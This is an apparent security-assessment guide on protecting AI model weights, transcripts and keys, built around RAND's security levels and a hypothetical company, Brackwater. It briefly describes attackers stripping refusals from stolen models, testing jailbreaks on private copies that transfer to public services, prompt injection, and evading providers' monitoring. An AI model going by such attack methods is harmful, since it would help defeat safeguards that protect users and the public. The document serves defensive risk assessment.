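A stolen key is the easiest loss to reverse, because the owner can cancel it and issue another within minutes, but it is hard to notice the theft in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case, traced by Google's investigators, in which an attacker inside a company's cloud account set up a group of AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Companies in IBM's latest breach survey took 183 days on average to identify a breach. The assessor should therefore rate a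 key by the worst thing a thief could do with it before anyone cancels it. Cursor's read-only key looked minor, but it led to other credentials and eventually to tampered software.

Nobody can take back a transcript once it has been copied. People can change a password they pasted into the conversation, but they can't change their date of birth or an illness they described. The same is true of training data, which may also contain a supplier's or customer's trade secrets.

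In a model inversion attack, attackers infer or reconstruct training data by analysing a model's answers (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). Someone who steals the weights can do this indefinitely, so an assessor should also treat the theft of a model trained on private data as a possible data breach. Retraining the model without that data protects the owner's copy but not the stolen one.

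Thieves can also make money from such assets through blackmail. SecurityBrief describes two cases from a Google report of September 2026. In one, attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release them unless it paid. It is unclear from the phrase "proprietary AI model" whether they got working weights. In the other, attackers stole source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets from a company that generates media with AI, and used them in an extortion attempt. A victim who pays cannot be sure that the thief has kept no copies.

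### What a thief can do with frontier weights

The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and bans customers who misuse it. The filters and bans work only on the developer's own service, so they don't affect someone running a stolen copy. The thief can also weaken the model's refusals with further training.

The harm from losing a model's safeguards depends on what they were preventing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. That isn't evidence that the models would have helped, but a thief would have them without the extra safeguards, a version the companies were unwilling to release.

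The developer also can't see how people use a stolen copy of the model, because their requests go to the thief's machines. Anthropic could study and ban 832 malicious accounts because the attackers were its customers. Techzine reports that a group linked to China already avoids the monitoring on commercial services by running open-weight models on computers it has broken into. If the stolen model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can't withdraw it.

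Stolen weights also help attackers prepare to attack the original service. On a private copy, they can try millions of prompts without being banned and study how each change affects the model's internal calculations. A prompt that gets past the private copy's refusals has a good chance of working on the public version, including in other companies' assistants built on it. The developer can partly undo this harm by retraining the public model to resist the attacks it learns about.

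### What the developer spent

As of July 2026, the most expensive known training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, are in 2023 dollars and carry substantial uncertainty. RAND's 2024 study cited $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An older Epoch AI study found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 frontier models. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is closer to a doubling each year, but Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so the most expensive run may have cost more.

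These figures cover only the hardware and energy for the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs accounted for 12% of R&D computing spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax.

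A developer whose model is stolen still has the model and can still sell it, but loses exclusive use of it. The damage is the income that goes to someone else as a result, not the whole training cost. That could be almost nothing if the thief is a spy agency that never sells access, but it could exceed the training cost for a company whose business depends on one model that no competitor can match.

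Denain and Wu's figures also suggest that source code and research notes may be worth more to a rival than the weights. They point out that a competitor who learns which methods work at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The rival can skip many of the failed experiments and use the methods in its next model as well, whereas the weights give it a copy of only one model. Rewriting the stolen code doesn't remove this advantage, because the rival still knows the methods.

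### The dispute over what stolen weights are worth

RAND argues that frontier weights are extremely valuable to a thief because they combine everything difficult about building a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. A thief can skip all of that and may also be able to infer the architecture from the weights, so the only remaining expense is the computing power to run the model. RAND put that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

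One objection is that models go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 topped a leading index of model performance on 1 September 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index*, 2026). Anthropic released its successor ten weeks later, on 9 November, during a price war between developers (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026). The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch AI research (summarised in Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

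The blogger Nicolas (2026) argues in *The moat is moot* that the value is in a laboratory's ability to stay ahead, which a thief doesn't get by copying one model. He agrees with critics of AI companies that individual models are commodities, and cites estimates that the price of a given capability falls at least tenfold a year.

If the commercial value of a stolen model fell at the same tenfold rate, the fraction left after t days would be:

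10^(−t/365)

About two-thirds of a stolen model's value would remain after ten weeks, a third after six months and a tenth after a year. The thief in the earlier example who needed 62.5 days to copy a compressed model would lose a third of its value before they could use it. But this assumes that a model's value falls as fast as the price of using an equally good one, and nobody has measured that for stolen weights.

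Another objection is that free alternatives are nearly as good. IBM made a similar argument about criminals who might clone a model through its answers. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress* reports that in March 2026 the leading US model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals, and Stewart describes China's AI industry as heavily open-weight. The China-linked group that runs open models on hacked computers apparently finds them good enough. However, a model with a small average lead can still be far ahead in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, which may be the ones a state would most like to steal.

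The cost of running a large model is a weaker objection. Kimi K3, an open model of about 1,400 GB, needs at least 18 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and in practice perhaps three servers with eight chips each. At Denain and Wu's assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips cost about $900 to $1,700 a day. In RAND's categories of attacker, amateurs with budgets of up to $1,000 could run the model for roughly a day, individual professionals with $10,000 for about a week, and a criminal group with $1 million for more than a year and a half. Many attackers wouldn't pay, since they can use stolen computing capacity.

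Running a stolen copy for a small group is much cheaper than running a business. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of that presumably went on research and training, but a thief who wanted to take over a developer's customers would still need a very large number of chips.

These objections mostly concern how much a thief can earn from a stolen model. They apply less to the damage a dangerous model could do, because a state that uses stolen weights to find flaws in other countries' power grids can go on exploiting those flaws after the model is obsolete. The clearest measure of severity is how much more harm a thief could do with the stolen model than with the best open one before open models catch up. This extra harm could be close to zero for an ordinary commercial model, where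 the sceptics are right, but very large for an unreleased model with unusual hacking or biological capabilities, where RAND is right.

### Bills from LLMjacking

The fastest documented losses come from stolen computing capacity. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which its threat intelligence group and Mandiant published on 2 November, draws on several incidents that Mandiant investigated during the year. According to the passage Greig quotes, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of these incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

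The attackers usually start with a stolen key, login or session token, then look for more credentials and wider permissions inside the victim's cloud account. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some criminals break in and others sell the access through gateways known as "LLM Mixers". These pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests to the victims' accounts. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that one such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a single victim's bill grew by almost $1 million.

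Several of the victims had never switched on the AI service that the attackers used, so a company with no AI products can suffer this loss if its cloud account allows someone to enable one. One attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to avoid controls, and watched the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.

In one of Google's cases, the attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Business Standard (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, described a May 2026 case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Someone who reads billing alerts once a day would be far too slow to respond in either case.

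Google's figures come from incidents serious enough for a company to call in Mandiant, so they are a better guide to a bad case than to a typical one. An assessor can make a more relevant estimate by multiplying the most that can be charged to a key in a day by the number of days before someone would disable it. If Brackwater's account allowed $100,000 a day and the company took two and a half days to respond, as Hugging Face did, the bill would be $250,000. With a cap of $2,000 a day, it would be $5,000.

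Stolen access runs up the victim's bill, and John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned that it also lets criminals launch cheap, automated attacks on other people. An assessor who counts only the victim's charges will miss the harm to those people.

### Survey figures on breach costs

The best-known figures on the cost of stolen data come from an annual survey that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. IBM (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million per breach across 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of these organisations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised connections to other software and wrong cloud settings, at 27% each.

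Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* lists the average costs by type of AI incident:

| Type of incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| **Model inversion** | $6.07 million |
| **Prompt injection** | $5.89 million |
| **Wrong cloud settings affecting AI** | $5.25 million |
| **Malicious models** | $4.94 million |
| **Model evasion** (inputs designed to make a model give wrong results) | $4.72 million |
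| **Compromise of connected applications** | $4.37 million |

None of these is the theft of a model's weights. IBM's other headline figure, $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches, covers attacks in which criminals used AI against any target, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of what the theft of an AI system would cost.

The survey drew on 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions, but its design limits the conclusions it can support. Emerging Europe notes that the researchers chose the organisations by judgement rather than at random, so margins of error don't apply, and that their choice over-represented companies with mature security programmes. The researchers extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and did not test whether the companies that declined to take part differed from those that took part. IBM also sells the kinds of product that the findings favour.

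The figures for AI incidents are probably based on small groups too. Emerging Europe reports that 21% of organisations had such an incident, or about 126 of the 602. If the most common types each affected 27% of those, no type had more than about 34 cases. The gap between $6.07 million for model inversion and $5.89 million for prompt injection could easily be due to chance.

Costs per record need even more care, because many costs, such as hiring investigators, don't grow in proportion to the number of records. The survey's average for customers' personal data is $192 a record. Multiplying that by Brackwater's 3 million transcripts gives $576 million, more than 100 times the average cost of a whole breach. A total of a few million dollars would be a more sensible starting point.

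SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes 63% of the average cost of a breach to lost business and to detecting and investigating the breach. In its survey, breaches that companies contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. Speed may not explain the whole difference, since bigger breaches presumably also take longer to contain. These figures are costs to the company, so they largely leave out harm to its customers.

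### A severity scale

The scale below has separate columns for money and people, because a loss that costs the company little can badly harm someone else. The assessor uses whichever column gives the higher level. The thresholds are suggestions.

| Level | Total financial loss, to everyone | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Minor** | Under $100,000 | No private information about outsiders exposed |
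| **2. Moderate** | $100,000 to $1 million | Private information about fewer than 1,000 people |
| **3. Serious** | $1 million to $10 million | Private information about 1,000 to 100,000 people |
| **4. Severe** | $10 million to $100 million | Private information about more than 100,000 people, or a few deaths |
| **5. Extreme** | Over $100 million | Many deaths, or lasting damage to essential services |

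If the company can stop a loss, as it can with a stolen key, the assessor estimates the damage up to the time when the company would realistically do so. If nobody can reverse the loss, the estimate has to cover the whole period in which the stolen copy could still do harm. A secret gets the same harm level as the most serious thing it gives access to. Very sensitive information, such as medical records, should go up a level.

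If a theft could have very different outcomes, the assessor should rate each one separately and give each its own likelihood, because an average would hide an unlikely but severe outcome. For example, the most likely result of stealing a frontier model might be that the developer loses $50 million in sales, which is level 4, with a small chance that someone uses the model to kill many people, which is level 5. Level 5 has no upper limit, so the assessor should also record the estimated loss beside the rating.

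A small company may want lower thresholds for financial loss, since losing $1 million could close it, but its size is no reason to change the column for harm to people. Gipiškis and colleagues write that deciding which risks are acceptable is partly a moral judgement, and that a developer's safety team or managers should not make it alone.

Brackwater's ratings might look like this:

| Asset | Likely loss | Level |
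|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned weights** | Memorised text about a few hundred customers; little value to a rival | 2 |
| **All 3 million transcripts** | Private messages from far more than 100,000 people | 4 |
| **50,000 transcripts on the analyst's laptop** | Private messages from up to 50,000 people | 3 |
| **Request key, no spending cap** | $250,000 in charges | 2 |
| **Request key, cap of $2,000 a day** | $5,000 in charges | 1 |
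| **Administrator key** | Opens all the transcripts | 4 |

The transcripts are two levels above the weights and quicker to steal. A thief could copy all of them in less than three minutes, over the same connection that would take 19 minutes to copy the weights.

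## Setting the level of security required

The theft of Brackwater's transcripts would do far more harm than the theft of its weights, so the two may need different protection even though the same host stores both. To decide how much protection each needs, the assessor has to specify which attackers it should be protected from. RAND designed its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for this purpose. A system at a given level can probably stop the class of attacker with the same number, from amateurs (OC1) to the best-resourced state operations (OC5).

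### From attackers and harm to a target

The owner first decides what yearly chance of loss it could accept for each asset, given the harm the loss would cause. The assessor then estimates how likely each class of attacker is to make a serious attempt within a year. As a cautious shortcut, the assessor can assume that any attacker stronger than the target level will succeed. The target is then the lowest level at which the chance of an attempt by a stronger attacker stays within the owner's limit. The figures below are invented.

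| Asset | Accepted yearly chance of loss | Attempt by OC3 | Attempt by OC4 | Attempt by OC5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brackwater's weights** (harm level 2) | 10% | 8% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | SL2 |
| **Brackwater's transcripts** (harm level 4) | 1% | 8% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | SL3 |
| **A frontier model's weights** (harm level 5) | 0.1% | 90% | 50% | 5% | SL5 |

Brackwater's two assets, the weights and the transcripts, face the same attackers here. SL2 leaves a chance of about 8.5% that an attacker stronger than it is designed to stop will try, which is acceptable for the weights but much too high for the transcripts. SL3 reduces that chance to 0.5%. For the frontier model, even SL4 leaves a 5% chance, which is fifty times the limit.

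The shortcut ignores the attackers that the target level is meant to stop, but some of them will get through. RAND says only that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" them, so the assessor still has to estimate the risk that remains with the controls in place. A key that opens both the weights and the transcripts needs the higher of their two targets.

### What each level adds

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it estimates are needed, based on consultations with experts. Each level from SL2 upwards includes all the measures of the levels below it.

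| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular updates, basic staff training |
| **SL2** | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, review of suppliers, outside security tests |
| **SL3** | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
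| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, egress limits built into hardware, chips that protect the weights while in use, four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

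RAND defines SL5 in weaker terms than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations.

RAND places each measure at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it counters. Bribery, for example, first becomes feasible for OC3 attackers, so the insider threat programme first appears at SL3. Only states are likely to be able to carry out side-channel attacks, so a company can leave the defences against them until SL4.

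Under this rule, the higher scores suggested earlier for amateurs who use AI mean that SL1 in 2026 may require some measures that the 2024 list requires only from SL2, such as continuously looking for and fixing vulnerabilities.

A system also has to meet all of a level's requirements. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not compensate for a gap in another. Brackwater could buy excellent protection for its model store and still fall short of SL2 because of the forgotten checkpoint in its old test project. RAND generally recommends that a company get the controls for one level working properly before it spends on the next, but a company that must move up several levels within a few years may have to start the measures that take longest early.

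The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed on details at SL3, but they disagreed about the basics at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts insisted on reducing the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

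### What developers have committed to

Most frontier developers publish a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the protections it should have. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The security parts of these plans and recommendations compare as follows.

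| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons** | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| **Ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind** | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
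| **Full automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research** | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, plus restrictions on insiders up to the chief executive |

For the second and third capabilities, Anthropic recommends SL4, which RAND designed to stop state operations, but doesn't commit to reaching it. It argues that if one developer paused to strengthen its protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. This may be a good reason not to promise SL4 unilaterally, but it doesn't make the weights any harder for a state to steal.

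Anthropic introduced a group of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic, 2025). Since May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard has expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats it covers. It also leaves out state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic explained that the danger from weapons-related capabilities comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. This reasoning is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but weaker if the thief posts them online, as someone did with LLaMA, because anyone can then use the model without its safeguards.

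Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability during development, OpenAI requires safeguards at that stage too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis, notes that High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical capability.

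That gap became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for weights. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. A pause delays development, so it is better evidence of commitment than a written policy. Later that month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework itself.

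OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as approval by several people. It says these measures are part of a security programme aligned with ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An assessor can check whether such controls exist, but the list doesn't show how capable an attacker they would stop.

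Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended protection in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, it stressed that the whole industry would have to adopt SL4.

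Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 set a goal of protecting high-risk models against insiders and most cybercrime groups, and acknowledged that securing models with critical risks would need further work. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 aimed to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", a wording that excludes states. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026), so an assessor should record the version and date of any policy they rely on.

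### What the law requires

These policies began as voluntary promises, but European and American lawmakers have since made some of their contents compulsory.

| Law | Who must comply | Duty on security | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026 |
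| **California's SB 53** | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights | January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a similar framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

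The EU AI Act gives developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not define the "adequate" protection it requires, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives some detail. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and choose measures that meet this goal. The code exempts a model from these requirements if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

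SB 53 leaves more to the developer, which writes its own framework and must then follow it. A company that promised little could comply with the law and still have weak security, although publishing the framework lets outsiders criticise what it promised. OpenAI uses its governance framework both to comply with SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU code.

The laws also differ on when a theft must be reported. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could lose its weights to a spy without having to report it under that heading. The EU code asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. Because these reports go to a regulator, the public may still not learn of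 the theft.

None of these laws covers a company like Brackwater, which adapted somebody else's model with comparatively little computing power. Its main legal duties come from data protection law, because of the transcripts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosting companies, deployers and users, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. This requirement would cover both Brackwater and its host.

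### Different attackers on one scale

Attackers with the same OC number can differ greatly. OC3, for instance, includes both criminal groups and insiders, who call for partly different defences. RAND's SL3 list combines the measures needed against both, so a company that implements all of them is covered against either kind of attacker.

This works for a frontier developer, which has to expect both kinds of attacker. A small company may have to choose between them, and could reasonably worry more about a dishonest employee than a famous hacking group. The scale also makes partial protection hard to describe. A developer might protect well against criminal groups but exclude sophisticated insiders from its target, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does, and calling that "SL3" would hide the exclusion. It would be more informative to name the attackers in the target, for example "SL3 against outside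 criminals, SL2 against insiders".

### Complying with a list

A company can also implement every control on a list and remain insecure. Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic published the controls it planned, including temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, sweeps for surveillance devices, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. All three have close counterparts in RAND's SL3 list, yet ASL-3 does not aim to stop every insider in OC3. Comparing the two lists would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which attackers the protections covered.

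RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warns that a prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs. It still defends having lists, because organisations that define their own requirements can reach very different ideas of good security. These differences matter most when a theft would hurt the public as well as the company.

Anthropic, by contrast, now considers fixed lists "overly rigid" for future models and would rather have developers argue that particular attackers are unlikely to succeed. An argument can fit the actual system better than a list, but it is harder to check, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. To address this, it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. Until they do so routinely, the assessor needs both a named set of attackers that the system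 should withstand and RAND's list to check for anything the argument has missed.

### Whether an online service can reach SL5

The frontier developer in the example needs SL5, but RAND said in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible". RAND also considered off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles insufficient to defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 is difficult to achieve because it isolates the weights from the outside world, while a public service has to use them to answer outside requests. RAND exempts weights in production use from this isolation, but says that more research is needed before production systems can meet the other requirements.

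Thiergart, whose task force is trying to make SL5 achievable, said in May 2025 that it was an open question whether companies could keep serving a model at that level. She listed several non-technical obstacles: US security clearances take too long for the industry, many key researchers are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She informally estimated that most frontier companies were then between SL2 and SL3, perhaps with some SL4 measures at the most advanced. The estimate is now well over a year old, but it gives a rough idea of how far companies are from SL5.

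There are two replies. RAND regards SL5 as an engineering problem because it left out measures that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. It thinks the work would probably need help from national security agencies, and it recommends developing sealed hardware that holds the weights and allows only a narrow set of operations on them. Thiergart argues for radically simpler systems, which give attackers less to exploit, and for adapting government methods where they fit. She says the effort could make attacks much more expensive even if it fell short.

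Neither reply shows that a popular chatbot can reach SL5 soon. A developer could keep its most dangerous models off public services and isolate them for internal research, where SL5 is more plausible. For public models, I would set SL4 as the working target and record top-priority state operations as an uncovered risk. In the example, that risk is at least 5% a year and the limit is 0.1%, so someone has to decide whether to accept the risk, restrict the service or not deploy the model.

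### A sensible level for an ordinary deployer

Most companies that use AI should aim for SL2 throughout, and add a few SL3 measures for their most sensitive data. RAND describes SL2 as mainly the fundamentals and the latest industry best practices, applied everywhere. The experts agreed most about the lower security levels, and thought many organisations already had much of what they require in place. RAND also advises companies at SL1 to rely on existing security products, because those that build their own are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix known ones. A small deployer aiming for SL2 would benefit from the same advice.

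The frontier developer needs more security because states have good reason to spend heavily on stealing its weights, and the harm from a theft could reach far beyond the company. If Brackwater spent millions of dollars protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence agency, it would be guarding against a very unlikely attack on an asset of little value to the agency.

SL2 does not cover insiders, which is a serious gap for an ordinary company. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In the example, Brackwater's transcripts required SL3, but the full SL3 list includes an elite outside team to attack the company's defences and close monitoring of the entire supply chain, including the air conditioners. Brackwater can start with the measures against its most likely attackers: fewer people with access to the transcripts, a second person's approval for bulk copying,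 and alerts on unusual downloads. These also help against outsiders, because a criminal with a contractor's login looks like an insider.

The SL3 requirement that suppliers' security match the company's own is also worth adopting, because many companies lost data through Fireworks. Until Brackwater has done all this, it should record the transcripts as below their target.

RAND wrote the security levels for model weights, so Brackwater has to adapt them to its other assets. If the rule that weights stay on servers also applies to transcripts, the 50,000 transcripts on the analyst's laptop violate it. Deleting them would bring Brackwater closer to its target at almost no cost.

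## Choosing standard security controls

Brackwater now needs controls that meet its targets of SL2 for the weights and SL3 for the transcripts. A control is any measure that lowers a risk, such as software, a locked door or a rule about hiring. Most of the controls Brackwater needs are those any company with valuable files would use. To choose among them, the assessor has to know what each can stop in an AI system and how it usually fails.

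### Deciding who can open what

Access control determines which people and programs can use each data store, machine and tool. Its main principle is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions their work requires. A thief who steals an analyst's login can read the analyst's files but not the weights. Least privilege also limits the damage from prompt injection, because an assistant that can open only the current shopper's orders can't reveal anyone else's.

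Access control usually fails gradually. Employees change jobs and keep their old permissions, and engineers in a hurry give a program access to everything rather than work out what it needs. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that a company can tightly restrict an ordinary database query, but has less control over what comes back from an AI search, which looks for text of similar meaning. The search software should therefore check the user's permissions before it passes any text to the model, since a model can't reliably withhold text it has been given.

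Programs need their own accounts too. In an outline of its planned AI controls, NIST (2026) suggests separate accounts for training pipelines, serving software and monitoring agents, each with access only to particular datasets, model artifacts and computing resources. If they share an account, the company can't tell which one copied a file, and a thief who takes over one program gets the permissions of all three.

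Authentication checks that someone is who they claim to be. Multifactor authentication requires something besides a password. One of its strongest forms is a physical security key, which checks the website's address and so won't work on a fake login page. The weak points are usually exceptions to these checks, such as a contractor's old account or a help desk that resets a login for anyone with a convincing story. A thief can also wait until a user has passed every check and then steal the session token, the piece of data that keeps the user logged in.

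Programs can't use a physical security key, so they prove their identity with secrets. A secret store gives these to approved programs and records each request. The most common failure is a copy outside the store, in code, a log or a support ticket. Old keys are another problem, because nobody remembers what they do or dares to cancel them. A store can also concentrate the risk, as at Hugging Face, where one stored item contained 136 keys. Making secrets expire quickly helps most with forgotten copies. If the credentials in Cursor's old agent records had expired after a day, they would have been useless to the thief.

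### Containing an intruder

Encryption in storage protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, and encryption in transit protects data from anyone intercepting network traffic. Neither stops a thief with a valid login, because the system decrypts the files for them as it would for the real user. Encryption also fails when the company stores the key with the data. The assessor should ask which accounts can read the decrypted files, as well as whether the files are encrypted.

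Network segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the others. It suits model servers well because they only need to accept requests from the application, return answers and load the weights, so the company can block almost everything else. It usually fails because someone adds a temporary exception and nobody removes it. Segmentation also does little for a cloud store that accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, since a thief with the right key doesn't need to enter the company's network. Megas and colleagues suggest tracking AI traffic separately from other traffic, so that after an incident the company can tell whether a person or an AI system started it.

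Patching means installing updates that fix known flaws. The software that trains and serves models changes quickly, and some of it, such as TorchServe, has had serious flaws. Companies put off updates because a small change can affect how a model behaves, and Megas and colleagues warn that the effect can be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. A company that wants to patch quickly therefore needs a test copy of its system and a standard set of tests. NIST proposes scanning for flaws when a system goes into use, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

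### Noticing a theft and responding to it

Logs record who did what, and alerts notify staff of suspicious entries. Both are most useful against thefts that take time. Alerts often fail because there are too many. Suppose Brackwater's programs open files 100,000 times a day, and a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day and soon stop reading them. A narrower rule, such as an alert when the serving software's account copies files to a new location, might go off once a month. A decoy works even better. If Brackwater leaves a fake key in its error logs, no legitimate program will use it, so any attempt to use it probably comes from an intruder.

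Alerts can also miss a thief with valid credentials, as they did at Uber. Since the logs themselves are worth stealing, Brackwater can keep a long history of which account opened which file, but a much shorter one of customers' messages.

An incident response plan sets out who can cancel each key, who can shut down the service and whom to call at each supplier. For AI systems, Megas and colleagues add cutting the model's access to data, tools and networks, looking for the problem in the logs, and restoring a sound version of the model and perhaps of its dataset. Restoring a model repairs tampering but does nothing about a stolen copy. Plans tend to fail because nobody has practised them, or because cancelling a key would break the service and the person on duty lacks the authority to cancel it.

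There is still little guidance on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work an update to SP 800-61, the agency's general incident guide, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

### Suppliers, staff and unneeded data

Supplier management covers the checks before a contract, the data and keys a supplier receives, and the supplier's duty to report a breach quickly. It is often only a yearly questionnaire, which records what the supplier chooses to disclose. Megas and colleagues rank each security outcome from 1, the most urgent, to 3. For companies securing their own AI systems, they rank continuous monitoring of outside providers 1 and assessment of critical suppliers before purchase 3. A small customer may need the opposite order, because it can rarely monitor a host's internal systems and has the most bargaining power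 before it signs.

Staff vetting means checking identities, references and sometimes criminal records. It can keep out a known fraudster or someone using a false name. But it examines a person's past, so it misses an honest employee who later becomes angry or indebted, and it doesn't stop a thief from deceiving an employee. Companies also forget to vet contractors, or to close the accounts of people who leave. RAND's 2024 panel rated planting a spy among new staff as likely infeasible for any attacker weaker than a state, so Brackwater would gain more from limiting what each employee can open.

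Data minimisation means collecting less data, removing details nobody needs and deleting what remains sooner. It works however a thief gets in, because records that no longer exist can't be stolen. It fails when copies survive in backups and test projects, or when someone keeps everything in case it becomes useful for training.

Software teams normally move code from less protected test systems to a better protected live one. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, point out that sensitive information shouldn't move the other way. A model trained on real transcripts also counts as a copy of them. A test system that holds such a model therefore needs the same protection as the live system, a rule that Brackwater's forgotten checkpoint breaks.

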